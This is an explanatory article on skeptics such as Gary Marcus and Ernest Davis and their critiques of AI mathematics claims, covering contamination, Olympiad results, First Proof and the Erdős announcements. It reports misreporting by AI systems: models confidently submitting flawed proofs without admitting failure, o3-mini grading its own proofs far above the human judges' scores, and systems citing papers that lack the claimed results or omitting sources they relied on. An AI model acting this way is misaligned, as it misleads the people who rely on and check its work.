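# Gary Marcus and other skeptics on claims of AI mathematical breakthroughs

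## Who are the skeptics, and what do they claim about AI and mathematics?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, both of New York University (NYU), are among the best-known critics of claims that artificial intelligence (AI) has mastered mathematics. Most of the claims they dispute concern large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting billions of internal numbers. It first learns to predict text, and companies can then train it further to work through problems step by step.

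AI systems now produce mathematics that professionals take seriously. Fortune (2026) dated the run of results from mid-2025, when models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but spent most of the post on what he thought people were getting wrong about it. Much of the dispute now concerns how the systems reach their results, how much help they get, and whether the ability extends beyond mathematics.

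### Marcus, Davis and the problem of unfamiliar cases

Marcus's view of neural networks grew out of his research on child language. In *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* (2026), a World Science Festival interview, he described his doctoral work with the psychologist Steven Pinker on how children learn the English past tense, including errors such as "goed" and "breaked". Neural networks of the time made similar errors, and some researchers took this as a sign that they learned as children do. Marcus and Pinker found that the networks relied on similarity and had trouble with new verbs unlike those in their training. People can understand such verbs because the rule "add -ed" works on any verb. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* (2024), Marcus repeated Pinker's example of a sentence in which Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev, which readers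 understand even though no other English verb sounds like it.

In a small 1998 experiment, Marcus trained simple neural networks to copy binary numbers, so the right output was always the same as the input. All the training numbers were of one kind, such as odd numbers, which end in 1 in binary. The networks learned to copy these and most odd numbers that weren't in the training set, but they failed on even numbers. The examples had taught them to end every output in 1 but not the general rule "copy whatever is there", which a person would have guessed after a few cases.

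A year later Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues reported in *Science* that seven-month-old infants listen longer to artificial sentences with an unfamiliar structure. They designed the task so that neither counting nor tracking which sounds tend to follow which would help, and argued that a popular class of simple neural networks could not do it either. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus drew these findings together to argue that the mind carries out a kind of algebra, with rules that hold for any value of a variable. On his account, a machine that reasons reliably would need explicit symbols and rules of that sort alongside its neural networks, which he has never argued for giving up.

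How far this carries over to LLMs is an empirical question, since the networks of 1998 had three layers and a tiny fraction of the training data. The theory has critics even for smaller networks. Mitchell and Bowers (2021) disputed the common claim, which they traced to Marcus's book among others, that a network can generalize only where new items share features with old ones. Marcus thinks LLMs still have the old limit, and his favourite evidence has been arithmetic. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) that still got many multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic records. He wrote that a 70 percent success rate would be great for free throws in basketball, but that a system that had learned the rule for multiplication would make no errors. However, errors that become more common as the numbers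 get longer do not by themselves show that the rule is missing, since people who know the rule also go wrong when they multiply long numbers in their heads.

The altered riddles Marcus cites are better evidence. In the original puzzle, a father dies in a car crash and a doctor refuses to operate on the surviving son "because he's my son". The doctor is the boy's mother. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) described a version by the statistician Colin Fraser in which the mother dies instead. ChatGPT still answered "his mother". Marcus compared LLMs to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give the answer to 13 × 14, though he granted that they are not literally lookup tables and do generalize "to a modest degree". He also claimed in the essay that LLMs "literally don't" reason through problems and that the approach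 had reached a plateau. The second claim was wrong, as models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad a year later.

Davis took his first degree in mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in 1976 was a Putnam Fellow, the top honour in North America's main mathematics contest for undergraduates. He has taught computer science at NYU since 1983. He specialises in commonsense reasoning, which tries to give computers the everyday knowledge that people leave unstated, such as what happens when someone tips a pitcher or closes a box. He helped to devise the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2023 paper he and Marcus wrote with others, acknowledged that machines had beaten the test.

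Marcus and Davis began publishing together in 2013, on psychology, statistics and AI, and wrote the book *Rebooting AI* in 2019. At first, only Davis wrote about mathematics. From 2019 he wrote critical reviews of papers that applied neural networks to it, and from 2022 he tested programs himself on college mathematics and on word problems, which require some knowledge of the world to set up the equation. Both men are interested in how programs handle that kind of knowledge. They later wrote joint posts about mathematics, covering LLMs' use of outside tools in 2023 and, in 2025, geometry programs, a test built from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and that summer's international contest.

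### What a neurosymbolic system does

Marcus wants AI that joins a neural network to hand-written rules or logic, a combination he calls neurosymbolic AI. The clearest mathematical examples are two Google DeepMind systems from July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2.

AlphaProof works with Lean, the proof assistant most used in AI mathematics, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of the company's Gemini model first translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into Lean's language. AlphaProof's own language model then proposed proof steps, a search tried them in different combinations, and Lean accepted or rejected the results. AlphaProof trained on each accepted proof, which improved its proposals and helped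 it solve harder problems. During the contest, it repeated this process on variations of the contest problems it had generated, until it found a full solution.

AlphaGeometry 2 divides the labour differently, with a language model suggesting what to add to a diagram and a symbolic engine making the deductions. For example, to prove that the base angles of a triangle with two equal sides are equal, it helps to draw a line from the top corner to the middle of the base, which gives two matching triangles. That line isn't given in the problem. Programs have been able to derive consequences from a diagram by rule since the late 1950s, but for decades nobody had a good way of choosing what to add. DeepMind trained the language model to suggest additions using a huge number of automatically generated proofs.

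Together, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six Olympiad problems in 2024 and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal notation, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours each. Marcus listed the announcement among the few AI reports that year to excite him. He objected mainly to the manual translation, which he called "a kind of cheat on the input".

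Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, said that logical reasoning cannot be made compatible with the way networks learn, because learning proceeds by small continuous adjustments while logic is all or nothing. AlphaProof gets round this difficulty because Lean only has to report whether a proof is valid, and the network adjusts to produce more proofs that pass.

Davis and Marcus gave a fuller assessment in *AlphaGeometry2* (2025), following their usual approach of crediting a result and then examining the conditions behind it. They called the work very impressive. The program solved 42 of the 50 Olympiad geometry problems set since 2000, or 84 percent, against 81.8 percent for the average gold medallist. But automatic translation from English had succeeded on only 30 of the 50, so a system that started from the English text could have solved at most 60 percent.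 The program's notation also could not express many simple geometry problems that a good high-school student could easily solve. "We are allergic to the hype but positive towards the work," they concluded.

Since then the meaning of "neurosymbolic" has broadened. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) counted an LLM that runs computer code as another neurosymbolic approach, though they conceded in a footnote that it was debatable whether a Python interpreter qualifies in the same way as a logic solver. In the World Science Festival interview, Marcus said that even the "harness", the ordinary software around an LLM, "is really symbolic AI". Almost every commercial system now has such software, so almost any success would count in the thesis's favour, which makes the thesis harder to refute but less informative. Evidence could still overturn the narrower claim that an LLM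 working alone, in ordinary language, cannot reason reliably about problems unlike those it has seen.

### Recalling a proof and constructing one

Testing that version requires knowing which problems a model has seen. Researchers usually measure mathematical ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for scoring and comparing systems. LLMs learn from enormous collections of text, which may include the benchmark's problems or their answers. This is called contamination, or data leakage, and it can inflate a score. Retrieval means recalling or looking up an existing solution instead of working one out. It can happen even when the test has no flaw, for example when a system finds an old paper that answers a question everyone believed to be open.

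Suppose someone asks for a proof that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6. At least one of the three is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by both 2 and 3, and therefore by 6. A student who memorized this proof will hand in the same answer as one who has just thought of it. Lean would accept both answers because it checks only whether each step follows, not where the step came from.

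If the question is changed to three consecutive *odd* numbers, the product is no longer divisible by 6. For example, the product of 3, 5 and 7 is 105. Someone reciting the familiar proof will get this wrong, as ChatGPT did with the surgeon, while someone who understood it will see that the product is still divisible by 3 but not by 2. Evidence about retrieval therefore has to come from outside the answer: from altered problems, problems newer than the training data, a literature search, or a record of how the system worked. Even then, the line between recalling a proof and constructing one is not sharp. Mathematicians build new proofs largely out of old techniques, and a model that combines known methods in a way nobody had tried is doing both.

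### Five different claims

Arguments about AI and mathematics often run together five claims that need different evidence.

1. *High scores reflect contamination.* This is a claim about tests. It loses force if a model does as well on problems that did not exist when its training data were collected. First Proof, a set of research-level questions from mathematicians, is a test of this general kind, and Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions in its second batch basically right.

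2. *The "solutions" are retrieved.* One earlier publication with the same argument is enough to establish this for a given result. In October 2025 the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, checked OpenAI's announcement that its GPT-5 model had solved ten of them, and the announcement fell apart within days, as the design firm ZURB recounted on its blog. A proof that specialists cannot find anywhere in the literature counts against the claim. So does a result that contradicts what the specialists believed, like the disproof of May 2026.

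3. *Companies disclose too little for anyone to judge.* Writing about that disproof, Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* (2026), complained that "we have a numerator but not a denominator". OpenAI had published a success without the number of attempts, and a success rate needs both. The missing number cannot make a correct proof incorrect. It matters for anyone who wants to know how reliable or how expensive the system is. Publication answers the complaint, and DeepMind did eventually publish: Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, set out AlphaProof's method in *Nature*, sixteen months after the announcement.

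4. *Humans or symbolic tools did much of the work.* There are two complaints here. The one about humans turns on whether a result is autonomous, meaning that the AI found it without human mathematical guidance, or AI-assisted, meaning that it depended on such guidance. A full log of the work would settle most cases. The one about tools fails if a model succeeds without them. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whose comments Marcus published in the same post, thought the real technical news of May 2026 was that step-by-step reasoning had done the job without the elaborate supporting software of earlier systems. For Marcus, of course, a decisive role for Lean is no embarrassment to AI, since he has recommended that kind of combination for decades. It embarrasses only the people who credit the LLM alone.

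5. *Success in mathematics does not carry over to other fields.* Lean can check a proof mechanically, and no comparable checker exists for a diagnosis or a business plan. Marcus likened the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and in his view changed little outside chess. Nothing that happens inside mathematics can refute this. The evidence would have to be similar gains, by the same models or methods, in work where no program can mark the answer.

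A person can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. Fortune reported that 16 researchers from 15 universities published the Leiden Declaration in June 2026, urging their profession to set rules on transparency, attribution and peer review. Someone could sign it and still believe that AI systems reason. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier granted that AI was producing "stunning mathematical results" but maintained that it was nowhere near as capable as an experienced academic mathematician. His judgment is about AI's present ability and has little to do with contamination or retrieval.

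Marcus himself moves between the claims. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) responded to a large release of OpenAI results that October by criticizing the company's disclosure, but he left open how general the system was. He wrote that it "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence), or it could be a clever use of Lean with no generality at all. Davis was just as noncommittal about the future in *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*, a piece of light verse. He judged the programs no match for human mathematicians at the time, then wondered how long that would last: "Forever? For a century? A decade? Maybe less?"

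## Do high scores on mathematics tests show reasoning or familiar problems?

### How leaked problems raise a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and a model's training data included 40 of them with their answers. The model recalls those 40 answers and solves 18 of the other 60 problems, or 30 percent. It scores 58 percent, almost twice its success rate on problems it has not seen.

More generally, if a fraction *c* of the problems leaked and the model can solve a fraction *p* of unfamiliar ones, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. The leak adds *c*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 points. Outsiders usually know only the final score, so they can't distinguish this model from one that had seen none of the problems but could solve 58 percent of them. A leak also raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. The same leak would add only two points to the score of a model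 that could already solve 95 percent of the problems.

Researchers usually estimate how much familiarity raises scores by writing similar new problems or altering old ones, then measuring how far scores fall. Two studies from 2024 did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems, known as GSM1k, and matched them to the originals in difficulty. Some models' scores fell by up to 13 percentage points on the new problems in the first version of their paper, and by up to 8 in the revised version. Several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to lose more, which suggests memorization,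 though the correlation was loose. Scores would also fall if the new problems were slightly harder, so the comparison depends on how well the difficulty was matched.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built a benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, by turning 100 problems from the older GSM8K benchmark into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did a little worse on these, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Scores fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered the worst-affected model's score by about 65 points and that of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5.

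Marcus took the study as strong support for his view that LLMs do not reason formally. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that most of the drops in score from new names and numbers were small enough to be due to chance, and that the new numbers tended to be larger, which made the arithmetic harder. The result with irrelevant remarks is harder to dismiss, but it shows that the models were easily distracted, not that they had memorized the original problems. Schoolchildren also tend to use every number in a word problem, and the study did not test people.

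### Davis's own tests

Tests can also mislead for reasons other than leaks, and Davis paid more attention to those. *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (Davis, 2023) looks at problems that combine easy mathematics with everyday knowledge. In one, George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four quarters and four pennies. George gives Harriet exactly 31 cents, and she returns half of her pennies. A solver has to see that George gave her a quarter and six pennies, and that these now belong to Harriet. She therefore has ten pennies and returns five, so George ends up with 66 cents. Davis wrote that at the end of 2022 no AI system could reliably solve problems like this.

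Davis also explained how a program could do well on problems it had never seen without understanding them. One had apparently learned from its training problems to multiply when the word "every" appeared and to divide when it saw "each". Most problems in the collection followed that pattern, so the trick also worked on new ones from the same source. It failed when someone asked how much Sam earned from mowing four lawns at two dollars for each lawn. Davis also found faults in the benchmarks, such as a problem that asked for four consecutive integers and gave the answer as "15.0". He called another team's reported success rate of 81 percent highly misleading because their system got a second try, with similar solved examples to help it, whenever its first answer was wrong.

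Davis doubted, however, that these weaknesses would matter much for proving theorems in pure mathematics, and later developments have supported that doubt. He pointed out that chess programs play very good chess even though they cannot reliably recognize and name a fork. He expected common sense to matter more in applied work and, with less confidence, in reading mathematical papers written by people.

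That summer Davis and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin then on leave at OpenAI, tested GPT-4 on 105 original mathematics and science problems, which could not have leaked. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), they gave the model either Wolfram Alpha, which does calculations and looks up facts, or Code Interpreter, which let it write and run Python programs. A year later, in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, one of the first models OpenAI had trained to reason step by step.

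| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical (32 problems) | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-Free (53 problems) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Motivated Numerical (20 problems) | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

The first set contains calculations of no particular interest, such as the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega. The second needs no calculation, and random guessing would earn 22.6 points. One question is whether two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan can live 100 miles apart. The lake is long enough that they can, but GPT-4 answered no with either tool. Aaronson wrote the third set, which contains problems that someone might enjoy bringing up in conversation. GPT-4 often had trouble using its tools, and once called Wolfram Alpha 40 times without finding the date of the Hundred Years' War. Davis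 and Aaronson guessed that GPT-4 performed overall like a middling undergraduate, but warned that the test was too small and haphazard for statistical conclusions.

Davis compared o1-preview to a strong mathematics or physics major with a calculator and Wikipedia. Most of its remaining errors involved spatial reasoning. It correctly described what an astronaut on the near side of the Moon would see during an eclipse, but it gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side, where the Moon blocks the view of Earth. It did well on twelve questions about whether three cities lie in clockwise order, by applying an obscure area formula to their latitudes and longitudes, though Davis ran only three of the questions and gave it credit for the rest. He wondered whether the whole method was in the model's training data or the model had put it together from other procedures, and thought this would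 be very hard to determine.

The problems and answers had been online for a year by then, but Davis doubted that exposure to them explained much of the improvement. The errors support his view. On one problem, o1-preview dropped a factor of π² partway through the calculation and got the wrong answer, even though the right one was online.

### FrontierMath and the problem of access

Another defence against leaks is to keep the problems secret. In November 2024 the research organization Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models solved under 2 percent. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, and around the same time Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

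In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the company's role. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, but said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch would withhold some of them from the company for independent testing. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it got about 10 percent. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, on a different selection of problems, so this result does not show that the company cheated. But nobody outside OpenAI could check its original score, and the verbal agreement was a weak safeguard against training on the problems.

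By September 2026, models had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Leaked problems could explain only part of that score. A model that had memorized half of the problems would still have to solve 88 percent of the rest to reach it.

Epoch has since built a benchmark from problems with no known solutions that could leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open problems from Thomas Bloom's database and required each proof or disproof to be written in Lean. With a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the other four models solved none. The drop from 94 percent is weak evidence of contamination, because Bloom picked the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting, and because a model may find a correct argument but fail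 to put it into Lean.

### "Proof or Bluff?" and the refusal to give up

For a short time after a new contest is released, no model can have trained on its problems. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Each model tried every problem four times. Four judges with Olympiad experience at national-team level graded the proofs, with two judges per problem. As in the contest, each problem was worth seven points, for a total of 42.

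None of the six models in the first version of the study scored above 5 percent. The later version covered eleven models, and seven scored below 5 percent. Gemini-2.5-Pro got 10.3 points, or about 25 percent, and a DeepSeek model from May 2025 got 12.6, or 30 percent. Of the four models above 5 percent, only Gemini was released before the problems were, so leaked problems cannot explain its score. Those four earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

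In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus (2025) worried more that the models never detected their own failures than that they scored low, since many professional mathematicians would also struggle with these problems. Each time a model failed, it confidently presented a proof with an error or a large gap. Davis and Marcus noted that AlphaProof can fail to find a proof but cannot produce an invalid one, because Lean would reject it.

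The study contains even stronger evidence for this complaint. Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade the proofs and gave them the marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges had given them 0.9. People could be fooled too. The AI researcher Lucas Nestler accused the team of faking its results and posted a proof by o3 as evidence, but Davis and Marcus found that the proof was invalid.

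Davis and Marcus took an objection by Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, more seriously. It concerned prompting, the wording of the instructions a user gives a model. They agreed that better prompts often help, but they wanted evidence that this was true here, since the companies had already designed these models for difficult reasoning. They added that most users are not experts in prompting, and that high-school contestants do not need anyone to tell them to think hard. Above all, they had seen no evidence that any prompt would make a model report that it could not solve a problem.

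The actual prompt weakens both sides' arguments. The researchers did more than paste in the question: they told the model that human judges would grade its answer for correctness and that it should not skip steps. But they did not invite it to say when it was stuck, and it had no incentive to do so, since a wrong proof scored no worse than a blank page. The study therefore showed that models did not admit failure without being asked, but not that they were unable to recognize it. In the later version, o3 twice conceded that it could not give a rigorous solution to problem 2.

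### First Proof

Mathematicians often have results that they have proved but not published, so they can test AI on research questions that aren't in any training data. A group of them began doing this in February 2026 with First Proof. They posted ten such problems, gave anyone a week to try them, and then released their own solutions. They did not grade the answers or check how much people had helped the AI. OpenAI judged that about five of its ten attempts were probably right. In a statement quoted in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, it acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, which the project's rules did not allow. Howlett reported that the companies' internal systems had done far better than their public models.

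For the second round, in June, the organizers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems were given 24 hours and no human help. They could use only publicly available models. Two or three specialists reviewed each solution without knowing which system had produced it, and a solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six problems and lost a seventh to a technical fault. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each passed on five, and one from Princeton passed on one. The organizers had looked for problems that needed an unusual idea and checked that several other public models couldn't solve them, so the scores may understate how well the systems would do on ordinary unpublished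 results.

Problem 2 shows that an unpublished problem can still be familiar. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently published a proof about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and he asked for a similar result about a different class of shapes. He wrote in advance that an AI would have to find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant, understand it, and translate the argument. Three systems translated the argument and reused his labels, and two of them never cited the paper. The answer did not exist in the literature, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense. The translations also count against Davis's tentative guess that AI would have trouble reading human proofs.

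On problem 5, about a random process, ProofCouncil found a different argument from the one in the human proof and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 4 relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and the paper it cited contained no such theorem. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder but tended to be further from anything in the literature. Her observation is a milder version of what Marcus has said since the 1990s, though it rests on only three problems.

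The reviewers complained most often about citations. Systems left out work they had apparently relied on, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. The systems also tended to write out the routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hard ones.

The third round, in October 2026, used ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and that each of the ten was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil used Astra as its main model but made many more calls to it and to other models. Its run cost $1,888 in total, compared with $36 for Astra's. This supports the prompting objection's general point that a model's score depends partly on how people use it. Citations had improved but were adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

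The organizers also began subtracting points for wrong answers, to encourage systems not to answer when unsure. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered. Even in June, without that incentive, systems had openly labeled several of their failed solutions as incomplete. Models can now sometimes acknowledge that they haven't solved a problem, which Davis and Marcus said they never did, but they don't do so reliably. The only system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, made major errors in every solution it submitted.

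### How much of the early gap was contamination?

Contamination accounted for several points of some models' scores on grade-school problems, but almost none of the best models' scores. It explains little of the much larger gap in 2025 between models' scores on the USAMO and on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying contest on which the same kinds of model rivalled top students. In *MathArena* (2025), Mislav Balunović and colleagues, including several members of the "Proof or Bluff?" team, found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME. But the best models also did well on newer contests that they could not have trained on.

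The more important difference is that AIME marks only the final number, while USAMO requires a proof. Companies had trained their models on problems with answers that a computer could check, and this affected how the models answered USAMO problems. On one problem, a model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions, then gave 2 as its final answer. The models' weakness was more in writing proofs than in solving new problems, and it did not last. Four months later, models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs.

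Contamination may still inflate some models' scores. First Proof noted that open-weight models had trailed the leading ones by only about four months on general benchmarks, a much smaller gap than the one in October. Familiar test problems could account for part of that difference, although research mathematics may also be harder for these models. Contamination can explain very little of the leading systems' success, since they produced correct solutions to nine of ten unpublished problems.

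## Were the skeptics right about the 2025 Olympiad and the Erdős problems?

### The gold medals of July 2025

In July 2025, four months after models had done badly on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its system had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for a gold medal. Both systems solved the first five problems completely and got no points on the sixth. Of the 630 human contestants, 72 won gold. The problems were new, so leaked answers could not explain the scores.

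DeepMind ran a version of Gemini Deep Think under the IMO's supervision, and the IMO graded the answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI ran its own test and had former IMO medallists grade the proofs. OpenAI announced its score before the students' celebrations had ended. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said he would not comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method in advance. Official grading did not resolve every question about the methods either. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl quoted the IMO's president as saying that it could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped.

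Davis and Marcus gave their view within days, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025). They called the performance "awfully impressive" and did not attribute it to contamination. They complained about disclosure, and wanted to know how the companies had trained the systems, what each problem had cost, and whether the systems could handle other kinds of problems. They also asked whether the systems had given up on problem 6 or made up an answer.

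One of Davis and Marcus's arguments was weak because it relied on the prose style of OpenAI's system, which is poor evidence of what else the system can do. The system wrote in clipped fragments, included reassuring remarks, and solved a classical geometry problem with more than 300 lines of algebra. Davis and Marcus took the odd style as a sign that it was not a standard LLM, and therefore doubted that it would be useful in as many fields as other LLMs.

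They also mocked Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, for writing that the result "may end up looking like a moon-landing moment for AI". They called this preposterous because the programs had tied for 27th place in a high-school contest. They described the contest fairly, but Bubeck was writing about how people might see the result later, so he could still be right despite the ranking.

Two statements in the post were easier to test. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year, and Davis and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". They also wrote that AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. The conjecture says that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. The program that proved it searched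 for a proof by applying fixed rules and had no neural network.

The claim about the Robbins conjecture was a reasonable summary of the record in July 2025 but was out of date within a year. The first strong test of Schmidt's forecast came in May 2026, when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. One such result does not make a system a world-class mathematician, who also has to choose good problems and develop theories, so the forecast, though not a fantasy, did not clearly come true on time.

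Davis and Marcus had based their doubts partly on the careers of IMO medallists, many of whom become competent but not outstanding mathematicians. They added that contest skills are far from the most important ones in research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, whom Riehl quoted, similarly said that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. The comparison with humans was a poor guide to timing, because students need years to get from the Olympiad to research and the models took less than a year.

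### Did the contest show anything new?

The research organization Epoch AI also played down the gold medals, but on the grounds that the contest had fewer hard problems than usual. Its article *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On Chen's scale, a 5 is easy by Olympiad standards and a 50 is "brutal". He rated the first five problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth 50. The contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

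AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five they solved at the 2025 Olympiad. Deep Think had solved one rated 30 for difficulty in May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability would have been visible.

Problem 3 of the 2025 Olympiad, the hardest one the AI systems solved, becomes tractable once the solver tries prime numbers in the stated condition, and both systems did this. They had more trouble with problem 1, the easiest for people. A person can see that one of the lines in the problem must run along a side of a triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle. The systems needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion.

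Epoch AI credited the systems with reliability. Each could submit only one answer per problem, and their five proofs had no logical gaps, although no program had checked them. Reliability had worried Davis and Marcus most in the spring, when models confidently presented bad proofs and graded them far too generously. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company's model knew it did not have the right answer to problem 6, and Epoch found this claim plausible.

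Riehl objected that AI systems often write several solutions and submit the one they grade highest. She compared this to a group of students who work separately and hand in only the best paper. She was right that this makes it unfair to compare the systems with human contestants. However, the method works only if a system can tell a sound proof from a flawed one. The models from that spring did this badly, so any system that succeeded this way had improved at it.

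Epoch's argument also implies that the earlier models were better than their scores suggested. Just before Davis and Marcus published their post, they learned that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had used the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems. Huang and Yang used a multi-step procedure and gave the model specific hints on two of them. In a separate test without their procedure, the model had averaged 13 points. Davis and Marcus added the result to their post and praised the report's transparency. The result also supported the objection about prompting that they had doubted in the spring, though the hints weaken that evidence.

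### The Erdős announcement, day by day

In October 2025, Columbia University mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026), problem 339 seemed to him too easy to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution.

The problem concerns a set of whole numbers for which every large enough number is the sum of at most *r* members. The question is whether the sums of exactly *r* different members must make up more than a vanishing share of all whole numbers. Erdős and a co-author raised the question in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, so a person could have spent a long time looking for the answer.

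On October 11 Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" the problem by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Bubeck himself put the quotation marks around "solved", as eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) shows, though it dates the post to October 12.

Sawhney then went through the other open problems with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. In an accurate but easily misread announcement, Sellke said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven more.

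In a post promoting the results on October 17, Bubeck described the work as finding solutions and left out the explanation he had given six days earlier. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

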